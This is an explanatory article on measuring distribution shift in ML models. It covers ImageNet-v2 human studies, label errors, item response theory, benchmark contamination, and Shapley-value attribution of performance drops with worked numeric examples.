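*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) tested whether ImageNet-v2 is harder for people than ImageNet by comparing how many mistakes they made on each. After weeks of training, five of the paper's authors each labelled 1,000 pictures from each dataset, shuffled together. They could consult 100 training pictures per class. The score is multi-label accuracy, which counts any label that reviewers judged correct for the picture.

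The last column below repeats the comparison on pictures that the labellers found quick, with a median time of a minute or less.

| | ImageNet | ImageNet-v2 | Drop | Drop on quick pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 84.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| AdvProp | 93.6 | 88.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| FixRes | 95.5 | 89.6 | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| Human A | 91.9 | 91.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 93.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
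| Human C | 96.2 | 96.7 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 94.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 96.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

All 72 models in the study lost 5 to 8 points, while every person lost less than 1. Shankar and colleagues conclude that robustness to small shifts is a real problem for neural networks, since the human results show that a classifier can do equally well on both sets. The human results agree with a smaller study of CIFAR-10 by Recht and colleagues, in which graduate students did no worse on the new images.

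Labellers A, B and C had reviewed the same pictures for the answer key, but they took a six-month break before the test. Labellers D and E, who had never seen the pictures, got the same result. With only 1,000 pictures sampled per set, any one person's drop is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so human accuracy could have dropped slightly, but not by 5 to 8 points.

This need not contradict the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues attribute to difficulty, because selection frequency and labelling accuracy measure different things. A crowd worker glances over 48 pictures and accepts or rejects a proposed label for each. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) contrasts this validation task with classification, in which annotators select all the labels that apply to an image. The labellers in Shankar and colleagues' study spent a median of 26 seconds on each picture and could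 consult reference pictures. Many crowd workers could reject the correct label for a small or oddly posed object that is easy to identify after a careful look.

The labelling times fit this explanation. The quick pictures included 756 originals and 714 new ones, a slightly larger difference than chance would usually produce. The new pictures may therefore take people a little more effort without causing more errors. But comparing models only on quick pictures, a crude way to match on human effort, reduces their drops by just 1 to 2 points.

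So whether ImageNet-v2 is "harder" depends on which human measurement one uses. The human scores show that the pictures contain enough information to classify them, but they can't show whether networks would recover the lost points by training on more pictures like these, because no one in this experiment retrained a network on the new distribution.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, accept the human result and argue that an ideal classifier would have no substantial gap. They compare models with each other to control for accuracy on the original test. Their measure, effective robustness, is

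$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{old}}(f)\big)$$

where β is the new accuracy that ordinary models with the same old accuracy get. By Recht and colleagues' straight-line fit, a model with 80% on ImageNet should get about 68.6% on ImageNet-v2. One that got 70.6% would have an effective robustness of 2 points. Almost all of the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested were close to the trend. Several trained on far more data beat it by 1 to 2 points, though others with as much data did not.

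Effective robustness removes the shared part of the drop, whether it comes from harder images or from a distributional difference that hurts every model trained on ImageNet in the same way.

### Wrong and incomplete answer keys

A test set can also look harder because its labels are worse. ImageNet gives each picture one official label, but a photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, which are all ImageNet classes. If the official label is "desk", a model that answers "screen" is marked wrong.

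Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, argue that pictures with more than one valid label explain much of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet-v2. By their count, about 48% of ImageNet-v2 pictures have more than one valid label, compared with 16% in the original set. They tested 315 models, which lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy by the official labels. When any valid label counted as correct, the models lost between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of them lost less than 1.

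However, the extra labels for the two test sets come from different annotation projects. If the ImageNet-v2 annotators were more generous, its pictures would have more valid labels and models would get more credit on them. There is reason to suspect they were, because Anzaku and colleagues themselves cite figures from Shankar and colleagues of 30.0% for ImageNet and 34.4% for ImageNet-v2, a difference of 4 points instead of 32. Shankar and colleagues made a fairer comparison by having the same people review both sets, and they found that the drop shrinks to 5 to 8 points.

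Anzaku and colleagues report an even smaller gap, 0 to 6 points, when they group pictures by number of labels and average the groups' scores. Each number of labels then has the same weight in both test sets, which is another kind of matching. But their printed formula can't be the one they used. It counts agreement over all 1,000 classes, so a model that named the wrong object in a one-label picture would still score 99.8% on it, while the best score in their table is 74.5%.

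The corrections for extra labels and selection frequency probably overlap. A worker may well skip a picture labelled "picket fence" if a bride and groom fill the foreground, so pictures with several objects tend to have low selection frequencies too. Subtracting both corrections from the 11.7 points would count such pictures twice.

Some labels are plainly wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set. At high accuracy, label errors can outnumber a model's real mistakes. *When does dough become a bagel?* examined the predictions of top ImageNet models that were still marked wrong and found that nearly half were correct, while 40% were obviously wrong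 to human reviewers.

Extra errors in a new test set's answer key widen the performance gap even if the questions are no harder, as mislabelled images do in a retraining experiment. New test sets are especially prone to this because fewer people have had time to find their errors.

### Item response theory

Selection frequency needs people, and people's sense of difficulty may not be a model's. Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and aptitude exams, estimates difficulty from a table of who answered which question correctly. Its simplest version is the Rasch model. The probability that test-taker j answers item i correctly is

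$$P(\text{correct})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-b_i)}}$$

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b the item's difficulty. Only the difference counts. A model with ability 1 has a 73% chance on an item of difficulty 0, a 50% chance on one of difficulty 1, and 27% on one of difficulty 2. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best reproduce the whole table. A question that only strong models can answer therefore gets a higher rating than one that weak models often get right.

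Recht and colleagues sketch a close relative of this model for images, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. If the images' difficulty has mean μ and standard deviation σ, a network of skill s has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Making every image harder by the same amount then moves each network down by the same distance on the scale inside Φ. Recht and colleagues' published accuracies fit this well. In the table, the prediction for every model uses a single shift of 0.33.

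| Model | ImageNet | Predicted on ImageNet-v2 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 43.4 | 44.0 |
| ResNet152 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 67.0 |
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 73.2 | 72.2 |

A single number predicts the results of four very different systems to within a point, although the first is not a deep network. We would expect this if the images were simply harder for every system. But Recht and colleagues rightly warn against taking the model as the true explanation. All four systems learned from ImageNet's training pictures, so a difference between those pictures and the test images could hurt all four similarly and produce the same pattern.

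In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) applied the Rasch model to public leaderboard results to rate how hard the questions in six benchmarks are for language models. The ratings for each benchmark used the answers of between 4,354 and 5,870 models. They held up on newer Qwen3 models whose answers had not been used to produce them, with accuracy falling steadily from the easiest questions to the hardest.

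The difficulty ratings mostly correlated only weakly with human measures of difficulty such as school grade, expert ratings and the length of the question or answer. More reasoning steps were associated with higher difficulty on GSM8K but lower difficulty on MATH. Two sets of questions that look equally hard to a teacher may therefore not be equally hard for a language model, so matching them on school grade or number of steps does little to control for difficulty.

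Difficulty ratings from models don't distinguish hard questions from ones with a wrong answer in the key, because models fail both. Questions with wrong keys therefore collect among the "hardest". Kordi and colleagues divide each benchmark into ten equal bins by difficulty. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that, on average, 3.3% of the answers in other test sets are wrong. If a benchmark had that error rate and all the affected questions fell in the hardest bin, they would make up a third of it. One warning sign is a question on which strong models do no better than weak ones.

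### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

Some experiments use difficulty as the distribution shift. Researchers train a model on easy problems and test it on hard ones, partly because hard problems with reliable answers are scarce. The drop in performance then reflects both hardness and distributional difference, because making a problem harder also takes it outside the training data.

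Kordi and colleagues fine-tuned seven language models on one difficulty bin at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training helped most on neighbouring bins, and the benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. When the difference was large, some models did worse than before training. This held in both directions, so training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either.

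When models trained on different bins are tested on the same bin, the difficulty of the test is fixed. The advantage of training on a nearby bin is therefore a difference gap, or close to one. The match may not be exact because the published comparison leaves out each model's own training bin. So a model learns something from hard questions that it doesn't learn from easy ones, and the two differ in more than success rate.

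Earlier results conflict on this point. Kordi and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues (2024) found training on easy data worked almost as well on hard test questions as training on hard data. If so, the difference gap is close to zero, and hardness explains nearly all of the drop from easy to hard questions. The results may conflict because the teams measured difficulty differently, with Hase and colleagues relying partly on human ratings. The bins are also very small for fine-tuning, since a tenth of ARC, a set of school science questions, is 117 questions.

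Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, avoid ratings by generating problems from rules. In one of their datasets, difficulty is the number of inference steps in an arithmetic word problem. They trained models on problems with 1 to 5 steps and tested them on problems with up to 18. They mainly wanted to know whether presenting easy problems before harder ones during training helps, and found that it made no consistent difference. Accuracy was always higher within the training range than beyond it, which they take as a sign that models struggle to learn the underlying rules.

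The table compares accuracy on 5-step problems, the longest in training, with accuracy on 10-step problems. The trained models learned by reinforcement learning on problems in random order.

| Model | Before training, 5 steps | Before training, 10 steps | After training, 5 steps | After training, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 39 | 5 | 90 | 60 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 75 | 62 | 98 | 94 |
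| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 66 | 33 | 80 | 53 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 98 | 83 | 98 | 88 |

Every model lost fewer points from 5-step to 10-step problems after training than before it, so training on short problems did not create the drop beyond the training range. The original models had no such range and still did worse on long problems, though their earlier training may also have contained mostly short ones.

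Accuracy drops partly because longer problems have more steps that can go wrong. If each step has the same chance of going wrong, accuracy at 10 steps should be the square of accuracy at 5. For the trained models, this predicts 81%, 96%, 64% and 96%, in the order of the table. The measured values are 2 to 21 points lower. This could be because steps in long problems are harder, as the model has more to keep track of, or because the model is unused to long problems.

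No choice of test problems can separate task hardness from distributional difference here, because a 10-step problem is both longer than the training problems and outside their range. Training a second model on problems with 6 to 10 steps would provide the missing T→T score. Mordig and colleagues didn't do this, and their hard-to-easy schedules only reorder the same short problems.

### Memorised questions or harder ones

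Language models learn from so much text that it may include the questions and answers of public benchmarks, a problem known as contamination. A contaminated model scores too high on the old test, so its score drops on a new one even if the two are equally hard. The usual check is to write new questions in the style of the old ones. GSM1k, from 2024, is a set of new problems written to match the school-level maths problems of GSM8K. Several families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, while the strongest models of the time lost little.

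A slightly harder test can produce large drops in some models and small drops in others, even if none of them memorised GSM8K. In the Rasch model, raising every question's difficulty by 0.5 lowers a score of 95% to 92%, a loss of 3 points, and a score of 60% to 48%, a loss of 12. It is safer to compare models that had the same score on the old test. If two models both scored 60% and one lost 3 points while the other lost 15, harder questions alone can't explain the difference.

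A panel of other models makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that a panel which has seen neither test gets 73% on the old questions and 62% on the new ones. By the Rasch formula, the new questions are harder by 0.5. A model under test with 90% on the old questions should then get 84.5% on the new ones, but it gets 75%:

$$90-75=\underbrace{(90-84.5)}_{\text{harder questions: }5.5}+\underbrace{(84.5-75)}_{\text{remaining drop: }9.5}$$

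The 9.5 points could come from memorised answers, or from a difference in style or subject that lowers this model's score more than the panel's. Using new questions written by the same writers on the same subjects would make the second explanation less likely.

The panel's models must not have memorised answers from the old test. If they had, their scores would also drop from the old test to the new one, and the new questions would look harder than they are. Ratings from public leaderboards are vulnerable to this, because the models on them may have trained on the benchmarks they are used to rate. Models from before the old test's publication are safer, but they may be too weak to answer the hard questions, and a question that no panel member can answer gets no useful rating. Human solvers avoid the memorisation problem, but Kordi and colleagues' correlations suggest that questions matched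 on human difficulty may still differ in difficulty for models.

Generated problems such as those of Mordig and colleagues avoid both difficulties. The evaluator sets the number of steps and can produce new problems for every test, so there are no published answers to memorise. However, these problems are more uniform than real ones, and a model may still have been trained on problems of the same general type.

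Wrong answer keys spoil most of these comparisons, but they can help detect memorisation. A model that memorised the test will reproduce the wrong answers, which a model working out its own answers would usually not give. If an old benchmark has 40 questions with wrong keys and a model gives the keyed answer to 30 of them, memorisation is the likely reason, unless the wrong answers are common mistakes that a model could make independently.

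## Order of the steps and scale of the metric

Retraining, reweighting and matching all split a gap by subtracting one score from another. Even with the same data and models, the split can depend on the order in which the calculation makes the changes and on the scale of the scores.

### Changing the mix first or the error rates first

In the two-group population, the error rises from 14% to 30% because hard cases become more common and because both groups' error rates go up. With the target's mix and the source's error rates, the error would be 22%. With the source's mix and the target's error rates, it would be 20%. There are therefore two routes from 14% to 30%:

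| Order | Part due to the mix | Part due to the error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Mix first | 8 (from 14 to 22) | 8 (from 22 to 30) |
| Error rates first | 10 (from 20 to 30) | 6 (from 14 to 20) |

On their own, the two changes add 8 and 6 points, or 14 in total. Together they add 16. The extra 2 points arise because the error rate rose by 5 points more for hard cases than for easy ones, and the share of hard cases rose by 40 percentage points (0.4 × 5 = 2). These 2 points count towards whichever change comes second.

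The Shapley value avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Here the players are the changes, and v(C) is the rise in error when only the changes in the set C have happened. For n changes, the part due to change i is

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{changes before } i,\text{ and } i)-v(\text{changes before } i)\big]$$

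For two changes this is the same as Kitagawa's average, which gives 9 points to the mix and 7 to the error rates. Treating the two groups' error rates as separate changes makes three changes and six orders:

| Order | Mix | Easy cases' error rate | Hard cases' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix, easy, hard | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Mix, hard, easy | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Easy, mix, hard | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Easy, hard, mix | 10 | 4 | 2 |
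| Hard, mix, easy | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Hard, easy, mix | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | 9 | 3 | 4 |

The part due to the mix ranges from 6 to 12 points, depending on the order. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of changes, but many orders share the same steps, so an exact calculation needs only the 2ⁿ combinations of n changes. Three changes give 8 combinations and twenty give about a million, so with twenty, researchers sample orders instead.

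### What the average settles

The averaged parts always add up to the gap, and the part for a distribution that did not change is zero. Swapping source and target changes only the signs of the parts. With a fixed order, the swap can also change their sizes. If the mix is changed first, going from source to target gives parts of 8 and 8, while going from target to source gives −10 and −6.

But the average does not predict the effect of either repair. In the two-group population, restoring the old mix would reduce the error from 30% to 20%, a gain of 10 points, while restoring the old error rates instead would gain 8. The corresponding Shapley values are 9 and 7. And if the team knows that the mix changed in January and the error rates in March, the split of 8 + 8 describes what happened, so there is no reason to average it with the split from an order that didn't occur.

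The orders can also disagree so much that the average means little. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) derives the Shapley values for a simple case in which the label is the input times a slope, plus noise. Suppose a model has learned the source's slope exactly. The slope is 1 in the source and 2 in the target, the average input moves from 0 to 2, and the input's variance stays at 1. Changing the inputs alone does not change the squared error, because the model is still right for every input. Changing the inputs after the slope has changed adds 4 to the squared error. The total rise is 5, and the Shapley value assigns 2 of it to the inputs, the average of 0 and 4.

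The result also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose a model reads three sensors and loses 12 points of accuracy only if all three become noisy. Each sensor gets 4 points of the loss. If an analyst treats the first two as a single change because they share a cable, the third gets 6.

### Attribution with a causal graph

Zhang and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide a change in performance among many possible causes. Their method takes a fixed model, examples from the source and target, and a causal graph, a diagram showing which variables directly affect others. The graph breaks the joint distribution into one mechanism per variable, such as how vital signs depend on age. The method assigns each mechanism a signed number, and these numbers add up to the change in average loss.

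The graph matters because the same data can support two different attributions. The following example adds a medical setting and numbers to a linear-model example from Zhang and colleagues. Illness severity Y raises a test reading X, so that X = Y + noise, and a model predicts severity as half the reading. Severity and noise both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the source, but in the target the mean severity is 2. The model's squared error rises from 0.5 to 1.5. DISDE would attribute the whole rise to a changed relation between input and label, since patients with any given reading are now sicker on average. With a graph in which severity causes the reading, the whole rise comes from a sicker population, and the test works as before. Someone who read DISDE's relation term as a fault in the test would therefore replace it needlessly.

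To find the loss when only some mechanisms have changed, the method reweights source examples. Each example's weight is the product of the ratios of target to source probability for the changed mechanisms. A patient with a ratio of 3 on each of three mechanisms gets a weight of 27. Large weights make the estimates noisy, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge some variance from this. The method also assumes that the graph is right, that it includes every relevant variable, that each mechanism can change without the others, and that whatever occurs in the target also occurs in the source.

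In one test, they trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at four hospitals in the Midwestern United States and applied it to four in the South. They had removed some older patients from the source data so that they would know one cause of the drop in performance. The Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that (about 30%) to the difference in age. Adding older patients to the source data and retraining then reduced the rise by 37%. This is good evidence that age mattered, but it can't confirm the 30% figure, because they didn't know how much of the rise age should account for, and retraining changes the model, which the attribution keeps fixed. The target sample was also small, at 250 patients.

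### Variables and subgroups

Feng and colleagues' method does not use the causal graph. It takes a model, labelled examples from both domains, and a division of the variables into baseline variables, such as age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. It first splits the gap in a fixed order: the baseline variables, then the other variables given the baseline, then the outcome given all the variables. This is the mix-first route, so it would give 8 + 8 in the two-group population.

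They then use the Shapley value to rank variables within the second and third terms, but the quantity they divide is not the gap in points. It is

$$v(s)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_s-\Delta)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta^2\big]}$$

where Δ is the change in loss among cases with the same characteristics, and Δ_s is the change that would result if only the variables in s had shifted. A variable scores highly if its shift reproduces the pattern of where the loss rose and fell. If the error rises by 10 points for women and falls by 10 for men, the average change may be zero, yet a variable can still explain all of the pattern. So a share of 40% does not mean 40% of the lost accuracy.

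Without a graph, the method models a shift in only some variables by assuming that those variables change first and that the others depend on them as they did in the source. A poor assumption should lower a variable's score, because the predicted shift won't match the real one. In a simulation where a shift in one variable caused a second to shift, this method ranked the first variable higher, while the three alternatives that Feng and colleagues tried ranked the second higher.

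The hospital readmission model lost accuracy on heart-failure patients. In a simple comparison of averages, nearly every variable differed between the two populations. The new method singled out two diagnoses: drug-related conditions, and substance-use or mental disorders in remission. Clinicians found this plausible because more than 80% of the hospital's heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use. The confidence intervals were too wide to determine which of the two diagnoses mattered more.

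Singh and colleagues look for the people for whom performance drops most, instead of explaining the average drop. Their method, SHIFT, needs a model, data from both domains, a minimum subgroup size and a tolerance for the acceptable drop. It uses one part of the data to suggest a subgroup and the rest to test whether that subgroup's drop exceeds the tolerance, so a group that looked bad only by chance should fail the test. SHIFT tests for changed inputs and a changed outcome separately, again in a fixed order with the inputs first. If either test finds a subgroup, a second stage looks for sets of variables that could account for the drop.

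SHIFT was applied to a model that predicts public health insurance, trained on data from Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a subgroup that made up about half of the Louisiana data. If that subgroup was equally common in both states, accuracy for everyone else fell by about 8 points.

Feng and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, had studied the same two states and found that income contributed most to the changed outcome, whereas SHIFT's analysis identified demographics. The set-ups may explain the disagreement. Feng and colleagues treated sex, age and race as baseline variables, which get no shares of their own, so their analysis could not attribute the change to demographics. SHIFT included demographics as one of the five groups of variables it tested.

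SHIFT's second stage also flags a set of variables as a possible explanation when its test fails to rule that set out. With little data, the test can rule out almost nothing, so a long list of flagged variables may mean only that the sample was small. The method is most useful as a guide to further checks. In a comparison of two hospitals, it flagged the number of emergency visits for both kinds of change, and Singh and colleagues found that the hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected this difference, the test for changed inputs no longer showed a significant loss in any subgroup.

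### Real videos and fake videos

All three methods need a loss that averages over individual examples. The supplement to *TwinD* applies the Shapley value to AUROC, which depends on pairs of examples rather than individual ones. A detector can rank a real video above a fake one because it scores the real video too high or the fake too low, and the pair alone doesn't show which. The split therefore replaces one class at a time, starting from a reference dataset on which the detector does well.

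The inputs are just the detector's scores on real and fake videos from the two datasets. There is no reweighting, so the method needs neither a causal graph nor overlap. For a detector trained on FaceForensics++ and tested on DeepSpeak v1, the four AUROCs are:

| | FaceForensics++ fakes | DeepSpeak fakes |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ real videos | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| DeepSpeak real videos | 87.8 | 81.1 |

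The gap is 18.3 points. Replacing the real videos first lowers the score by 11.6 points, and replacing the fakes then lowers it by another 6.7. In the other order, the new fakes raise the score by 0.5 points, and the new real videos then lower it by 18.8. Averaged over the two orders, the real videos account for 15.2 points and the fakes for 3.1. The new fakes lower the score in only one order, but the real videos account for most of the gap in both, so the detector fails mostly by treating unfamiliar real videos as fake. Real videos also account for most of the average gap over 19 test datasets, with 4.4 points compared with 0.7 for fakes.

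The two parts of the split are measured relative to the reference dataset. Suppose a detector gives the reference's real video a score of 0.1 and its fake 0.2, and gives the target's real video 0.4 and its fake 0.6. It ranks the videos perfectly within each dataset, so the gap is zero. But the target's real video scores above the reference's fake, so the split gives a loss of 50 points from real videos and a gain of 50 from fakes. These numbers reflect a problem that AUROC within each dataset doesn't measure, which is that no single threshold works for both datasets.

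### Points, odds and error ratios

Now suppose that S→S is 99%, T→T is 95% and S→T is 80%. In accuracy points, the hardness gap is 4 and the difference gap is 15, so hardness accounts for 21% of the performance gap. The log-odds of an accuracy a, ln(a / (1 − a)), are 4.60 for 99%, 2.94 for 95% and 1.39 for 80%. On this scale, hardness accounts for 51% of the gap.

| Scale | Hardness gap | Difference gap | Hardness as a share |
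|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy points | 4 | 15 | 21% |
| Log-odds | 1.65 | 1.56 | 51% |
| Logarithm of the error rate | 1.61 | 1.39 | 54% |

The last row compares ratios of errors. The error rate rises fivefold from 1% to 5%, then fourfold from 5% to 20%. For a single set of three scores, a change of scale keeps the scores in the same order, so it can't reverse the sign of either part. But it can change which part is larger, as it does here.

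Scale also affects how much the order of changes matters. Suppose one change doubles an error rate of 1% and another triples it, so together they raise it to 6%. In percentage points, the doubling adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes second. On a logarithmic scale, it adds ln 2 in either order, so there is no need to average over the two orders.

Neither scale is correct in general. Points measure extra mistakes per hundred cases, which is what matters to an operator. Ratios and log-odds are better for comparing reliability when scores are close to 100%, where even large relative changes in the error rate amount to few points. A drop from 99.9% to 99.5% is only 0.4 points, but it means five times as many errors. The tiny hardness gaps for speech detectors may also be large as ratios. A gap of 0.1 points could be a rise in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, or from 5% to 5.1%, and the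 published tables don't show which. Reporting all three scores lets readers convert the split to whichever scale they need.

At the other end of the scale, a two-class detector that has lost all useful information should have an equal error rate of about 50%, so a larger error needs another explanation. In Müller and colleagues' results, LCNN's difference gap of 79.7 points on In-the-Wild implies an S→T error of at least 79.7%. If that is right, the detector separates genuine from fake speech fairly well but in the wrong direction, and reversing its scores would reduce the error to about 20% or less. A cue that accompanies fakes in the training data and genuine clips in the new data could cause this. Lost information could account for at most about 50 points of the error, so an average that includes LCNN would overstate how much information the detectors had lost.

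### Robustness relative to a trend

Ceilings also complicate comparisons between models. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model drops from 80% to 75% on a new test set and another drops from 90% to 76%. The second loses more accuracy but still scores higher on the new data. To compare such models fairly, they use effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on the new test set is above the trend for ordinary models with the same original accuracy.

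They fit the trend as a straight line on the log-odds scale, using 78 standard ImageNet models. A constant loss of 0.6 in log-odds, for instance, has very different effects in points:

| Original accuracy | Accuracy after losing 0.6 in log-odds | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 45.1% | 14.9 |
| 80% | 68.7% | 11.3 |
| 90% | 83.2% | 6.8 |
| 98% | 96.4% | 1.6 |

A newer model can therefore show a smaller drop just by being more accurate, without being any more robust in this sense.

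High effective robustness doesn't make a model useful, since a model can be above the trend because its accuracy on the original data fell. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the shifted data compared with the same model before the intervention. In one of their shifts, a model's score depends on its worst prediction among several nearly identical video frames. Models trained to resist small adversarial changes were 6.7 points above the trend on this test, but those based on ResNet-50 were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the ordinary ResNet-50.

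A trend is also less reliable when it fits the data poorly. The trend explained almost all of the variation for ImageNet-v2, but only 83% for a smaller set of video frames. A single line doesn't fit ImageNet-A, whose images were chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and stronger ones gain at least 8 points for each extra point on ImageNet.

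A more basic objection is that the measure assumes the original test set represents every model's source. A model trained on the target itself might score 80% there and 68% on the original test. Under the trend in the table, a model that scores 68% on the original test should score about 54% on the target, so this one has an effective robustness of 26 points. Yet it has shown no robustness, because it was trained on the target and its accuracy fell 12 points on the other distribution. The same problem affects comparisons between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on large web collections, because neither ImageNet nor ImageNet-v2 is the source for the web-trained models. A fairer comparison would also test each model on data like its own training data.

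### Error bars on the parts

The parts of a gap are differences between noisy scores, so they need error bars of their own. With n_S source and n_T target test examples, the sampling error of the hardness gap is

$$\text{SE}(\text{hardness})=\sqrt{\frac{a_S(1-a_S)}{n_S}+\frac{a_T(1-a_T)}{n_T}}$$

where a_S is S→S and a_T is T→T. The difference gap compares two models on the same examples, so only the examples on which exactly one of them is right contribute. If the target-trained model alone is right on a share b of the examples and the source-trained model alone on a share c, then

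$$\text{SE}(\text{difference})=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n_T}}$$

For scores of 99, 95 and 80 with 2,000 test examples on each side, the hardness gap is 4 ± 1.0 points at 95% confidence. With b = 17% and c = 2%, the difference gap is 15 ± 1.8 points.

These intervals treat the trained models as fixed, but retraining with another random seed changes the scores. If each of the three scores has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, and the researcher averages five runs, the intervals widen to roughly ±1.6 and ±2.2. Adding test examples reduces only the uncertainty that comes from the test set, so reducing the rest requires more training runs.

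A bootstrap can account for variation in both the training runs and the test examples by resampling them together, using the same resampled target examples for both models. If the data contains many clips per speaker or many scans per patient, the bootstrap should resample whole speakers or patients, because similar examples carry less information than independent ones.

The parts of a gap are much less stable when expressed as shares of the gap than when expressed in points. The table shows how two small chance errors change the hardness share of a 20-point gap and a 2-point gap, each split equally between hardness and distributional difference.

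| True gap | True hardness share | Share if T→T comes out 1 point too low | Share if S→T comes out 1.5 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| 2 points | 50% | 100% | 200% |

The errors are the same size in both rows, but calculating a share divides them by the gap. When the interval for the gap includes zero, the share can be any number, positive or negative, so it is better not to report one.

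*TwinD* has an example of this. Adding more varied real videos, and fakes made from them, to a detector's training data changed its AUROC on the IDForge dataset by −0.1 points, averaged over three training runs. The real-video part of the change was +0.3 and the fake part was −0.3, with the rest due to rounding and a small change on the reference dataset. The real-video share of the total would be −300%. Between runs, the total ranged from −0.4 to +0.1 and the real-video part from −0.2 to +0.8, so even their signs are uncertain. On DeepSpeak v1, the same training change raised AUROC by 12.6 points. The real-video part was 10.8, ranging from 9.4 to 11.9, so its share of about 86% is meaningful.
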